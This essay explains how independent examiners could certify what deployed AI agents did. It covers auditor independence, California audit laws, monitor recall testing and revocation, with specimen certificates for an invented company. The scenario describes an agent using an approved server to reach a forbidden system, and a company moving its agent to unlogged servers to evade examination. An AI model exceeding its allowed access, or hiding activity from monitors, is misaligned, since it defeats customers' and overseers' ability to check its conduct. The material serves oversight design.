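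Unannounced visits also help. Suppose the company moves its agent to an unlogged server on nine days of the half-year. An examiner who visits on five random, unannounced days has a 23 per cent chance of being there on at least one of those days, and no chance if the company knows the dates in advance. Because 23 per cent is low, the examiner also needs people inside the company to come forward. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who reveal concealed information.

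If an operator refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) builds a similar rule into a four-point rating. The lowest rating means the assessor did not get enough access, and if any stage of the system's life cycle receives it, the whole system does too. This removes the advantage of hiding the worst area and letting the assessor praise the rest.

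### Who examines and who pays

An examiner paid by the operator has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say payment should not depend on the result, but point out that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still think future work depends on a favourable result. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require a cooling-off period when people move between the auditor and the company.

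Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once the client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An examiner that earns £5 million a year and charges the invented company £400,000 gets 8 per cent of its income from that company. If the company also bought £400,000 of advice from the examiner, the share would be about 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues think the limit might have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few companies to audit.

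The ties can also be commercial or personal. Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies and that some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so an examiner with the necessary expertise and no ties may be hard to find. Disclosing such ties lets readers discount the conclusion, but doesn't make the examiner independent.

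Someone other than the company could pay the examiner. Under the IAASB's rules, the users of a report, a legislature or another third party may hire the examiner. The invented company's customers could share the fee, or an insurer could pay it and include the cost in the premium. Their contract with the company would then have to guarantee the examiner access, because the examiner would have no contract with the company itself. Brundage and colleagues require payment by someone other than the audited company at AAL-3, and wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

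### State law and the White House accord

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. Its governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 has to register with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

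A certificate that states only what an agent did may therefore fall outside AB 1405, although an examiner who also assesses a legally required filter may fall within it. The report on a covered audit must include the audit's scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and a signed and dated statement. The auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign to the audit anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit.

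SB 813 adds a tier of approved auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), but doesn't require companies to have an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can reuse SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 work after checking for gaps, so these audits also tend to focus on controls.

On 18 September the governor brought some deadlines forward. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the register of auditors, so auditors should confirm the date with the state. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside AI companies and on requiring reports of events in which a company loses control of its AI. Such reports would concern behaviour and could help an examiner find violations.

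The voluntary White House accord touches on both how AI systems behave and how companies manage safety. The companies pledge to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions. But the outside auditor or evaluator that NPR describes would assess the companies' safety practices, so a company could keep its promise of an outside assessment without anyone certifying what its agents did.

### Two specimen certificates

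The first certificate for the running example claims too much:

> **Certificate of Safe AI Operation**
>
> We certify that the company's AI agent operated safely and within its approved limits in the first half of 2026. We monitored 100 per cent of its activity with advanced AI technology and found no violations. Customers can continue to use the agent with confidence.

The second is based on the same evidence and is defensible:

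> **Independent assurance report on the outgoing connections of the office agent, 1 January to 30 June 2026**
>
> 1. *Conclusions.* In our opinion, the agent stayed within bound A and opened no connection to an address outside the approved list (reasonable assurance). The agent broke bound B on 9 April, when it used an approved server to reach a system outside the list. We may have missed other violations of bound B.
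> 2. *System and version.* The company ran the office agent for customers on ten named servers. The agent used model version 4.1 until 19 April and version 4.2 from 20 April.
> 3. *Bounds.* Bound A is that the agent opens no connection to an address that is not on the approved list at the time. Bound B is that the agent causes no approved server to connect to such an address. Removing a server from the list takes effect after five minutes. Blocked attempts are not violations.
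> 4. *Period.* This report covers 00:00 on 1 January to 24:00 on 30 June 2026, Coordinated Universal Time.
> 5. *Coverage.* The company logged 1,000,000 runs and its model supplier billed for 1,004,200. Of the other 4,200, 2,900 were repeated requests that led to no action, 600 were engineers' tests, and 700 were customers' runs on 9 and 10 May, when one server kept no log. For bound A, we examined the cloud provider's record of all traffic from the ten servers. For bound B, we examined 996,000 logged runs.
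> 6. *Procedures.* We compared the list of servers with the cloud provider's bill. A program compared every recorded connection with the dated versions of the approved list. For bound B, a monitor read the runs together with the approved servers' logs. Two people reviewed each of its 1,000 alerts, and others read 3,000 unflagged runs chosen at random.
> 7. *Recall.* The monitor and reviewers together caught 95 of 100 violations planted in copies of version 4.1 runs and 97 of 100 for version 4.2. These results apply only to the types of violation listed in the annex.
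> 8. *Exclusions.* For bound B, we excluded the 700 unlogged runs and the 4,000 runs of a customer who refused us access. For both bounds, we excluded the 600 tests, use by the company's own staff, and the company's other AI systems.
> 9. *Exceptions found.* We found the violation of 9 April. The filter was off from 20 to 28 March and restarted 26 times, but the traffic record contains no forbidden connection from those times. We give no opinion on the company's controls.
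> 10. *Terms and status.* The company paid our fee, which is 8 per cent of our annual income. We assumed that it did not deliberately conceal systems or records from us. The lead examiner signed this report on 15 August 2026. Readers should check the public register before relying on it.

The table explains what each clause adds.

| Clause | Wording of the first certificate | Reason for the wording of the second |
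|---|---|---|
| System and version | "The company's AI agent" | The company changed the model in April and may run other agents |
| Bounds | "Safely and within its approved limits" | No event would clearly prove "safely" false, and "limits" could mean bound A or bound B |
| Period | "The first half of 2026" | The time zone settles whether a connection around midnight on 30 June counts |
| Coverage | "100 per cent of its activity" | The monitor could read only logged runs, and the bill reveals 700 other runs for customers |
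| Procedures | "Advanced AI technology" | Another examiner could repeat the described checks and look for weaknesses |
| Recall | Not mentioned | A monitor that misses half of all violations could also report a clean result |
| Exclusions | Not mentioned | The customer who refused access, for example, learns that the search left out its runs |
| Exceptions found | "No violations" | This is true of bound A and false of bound B |
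| Conclusions | "Continue to use the agent with confidence" | The evidence supports an opinion about the past, not a promise about the future |
| Terms and status | Not mentioned | The reader can judge the examiner's independence and find later corrections |

At 95 per cent confidence, the lower limits on recall are about 90 per cent for version 4.1 and 92 per cent for version 4.2. The examiner should not apply these limits to bound A, because a program checks that bound by comparing addresses and the main doubt is whether the traffic record is complete.

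The company might ask the examiner to leave out bound B after learning about the violation in April. The ban on changing the terms without reasonable justification applies here too. If the examiner agreed, the certificate on bound A would still be true, but its readers would not learn of a violation the examiner had confirmed.

If the examiner had found no violation of bound B, the 4,700 excluded runs would still prevent a clean conclusion on the whole period. IAASB provides for a qualified conclusion in such cases, which states that the claim holds "except for" the possible effects of what the examiner couldn't check. If customers had refused access to 600,000 runs, the examiner would probably have to disclaim, which means giving no conclusion. An adverse conclusion states that the claim is wrong, as it is for bound B. The certificate still lists the exclusions in that case, because the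 excluded runs may contain more violations.

### Expiry, correction and revocation

The examiner in the example waits 46 days after the end of the period before signing, which leaves time for a second search and for replies from outsiders. Some of the incidents of 2026 took longer than that to discover, so the certificate needs terms for ending it and for correcting it if it turns out to be wrong.

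Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when the conditions it names no longer hold. But they admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should require a new examination, and they warn auditors not to overreact to small changes.

The invented company and its examiner could agree beforehand on which changes would end the certificate's use as evidence about current operation. The list would include a new model, a new tool for sending commands or a new filter, but not a new colour scheme. The company would notify the examiner of anything in between, such as a change to the agent's instructions, and the examiner would decide within ten days. If a change did end that use, the register could mark the certificate "past period only".

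A certificate may also turn out to have been wrong from the start. Under IAASB's rules, the examiner has no duty to search for new facts after signing, but an examiner who learns of a fact that might have changed the report must respond appropriately, which may mean discussing it with the company or taking "other action". The rules leave much of the response unspecified, so the contract should set out the steps.

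Suppose that on 3 September the owner of a server reports a connection from the agent on 17 May. The contract could require this:

1. Within two working days, the examiner marks the conclusion on bound A "under review" in the register. The company can't prevent this.
2. The examiner compares the owner's log with the cloud provider's traffic record, and asks the company for an explanation.
3. If the connection broke the bound, the examiner revokes the conclusion and publishes the date of the violation, the reason the examination missed it and the date of the revocation.
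4. The examiner notifies every customer who registered to receive corrections, and checks other certificates that relied on the same method.

The last step matters if the traffic record had a gap, because every certificate based on the same provider's records could have the same fault, even though nobody has complained about the other operators.

Hillier's draft provides for a public registry in which a certificate can be superseded or revoked. The registry should make clear which of these happened. If it shows only that a newer certificate has replaced the old one, an operator can present a revocation as a routine renewal. The original text should also stay available, so that anyone who relied on it can see what it said. Readers need to check the registry even if a certificate's digital signature is valid, because the signature remains valid after the certificate is revoked.

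Operators will want a badge for their websites. IAASB allows an examiner to use such a symbol only if a written report is readily available, and suggests linking the two. For an AI agent, the link should lead to the certificate's entry in the register, where the reader will see any change of status. The examiner must also keep enough evidence to reopen the case. California will require registered auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq.

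### Do the qualifications make the certificate useless?

A customer might object that a certificate with ten qualifying clauses leaves nothing to rely on. Readers who understand recall and scope limitations may want to see the evidence anyway, and everyone else will notice the word "certificate" or "assurance" and assume the agent is safe.

This problem is familiar in financial auditing, where accountants call the difference between what auditors promise and what the public expects the "expectation gap". Auditing rules don't close this gap. The IAASB's definition of materiality lets the examiner assume that readers know the subject reasonably well and will study the information with reasonable diligence, which isn't true of many people who see a badge on a website. Fieldguide's statement that its certified agents "operate safely" is an example of the broad claims that can follow, though one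 example doesn't show how common such claims are.

The objection is a good reason to change the order and language of a certificate, but a poor reason to remove its limits. Without them, the first specimen is easy to understand and gives customers a false impression about the violation in April. The second specimen starts with its conclusions so that a reader who stops after one paragraph still learns about that violation. The company could also publish a short summary:

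*From January to June 2026, the agent opened no connection outside its approved list. Once, in April, it used an approved server to reach a system outside the list, and there may have been other cases that the examiner missed. The examiner did not assess the quality of the agent's work or predict how it will behave in future.*

A layperson can understand the agreed summary without knowing what recall means, and an insurer can find the numbers in the clauses. The contract should require the company to use that summary in its advertising, because the examiner can't control how a marketing department shortens the full report.

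The examiner can also test the wording before signing. Twenty customers could read the draft and answer whether the agent ever reached a forbidden system, whether the certificate covers the company's own tests, and whether it guarantees anything about July. If six of them think it guarantees something about July, the examiner should rewrite the sentence that misled them.

If half the runs had no log and the company refused access to its traffic record, an accurate certificate would consist almost entirely of exclusions, however it was worded. The IAASB requires an examination to have a rational purpose, and tells the examiner not to accept one as an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would prevent the examiner from reaching a conclusion. In that case the examiner should decline the work and issue no certificate.
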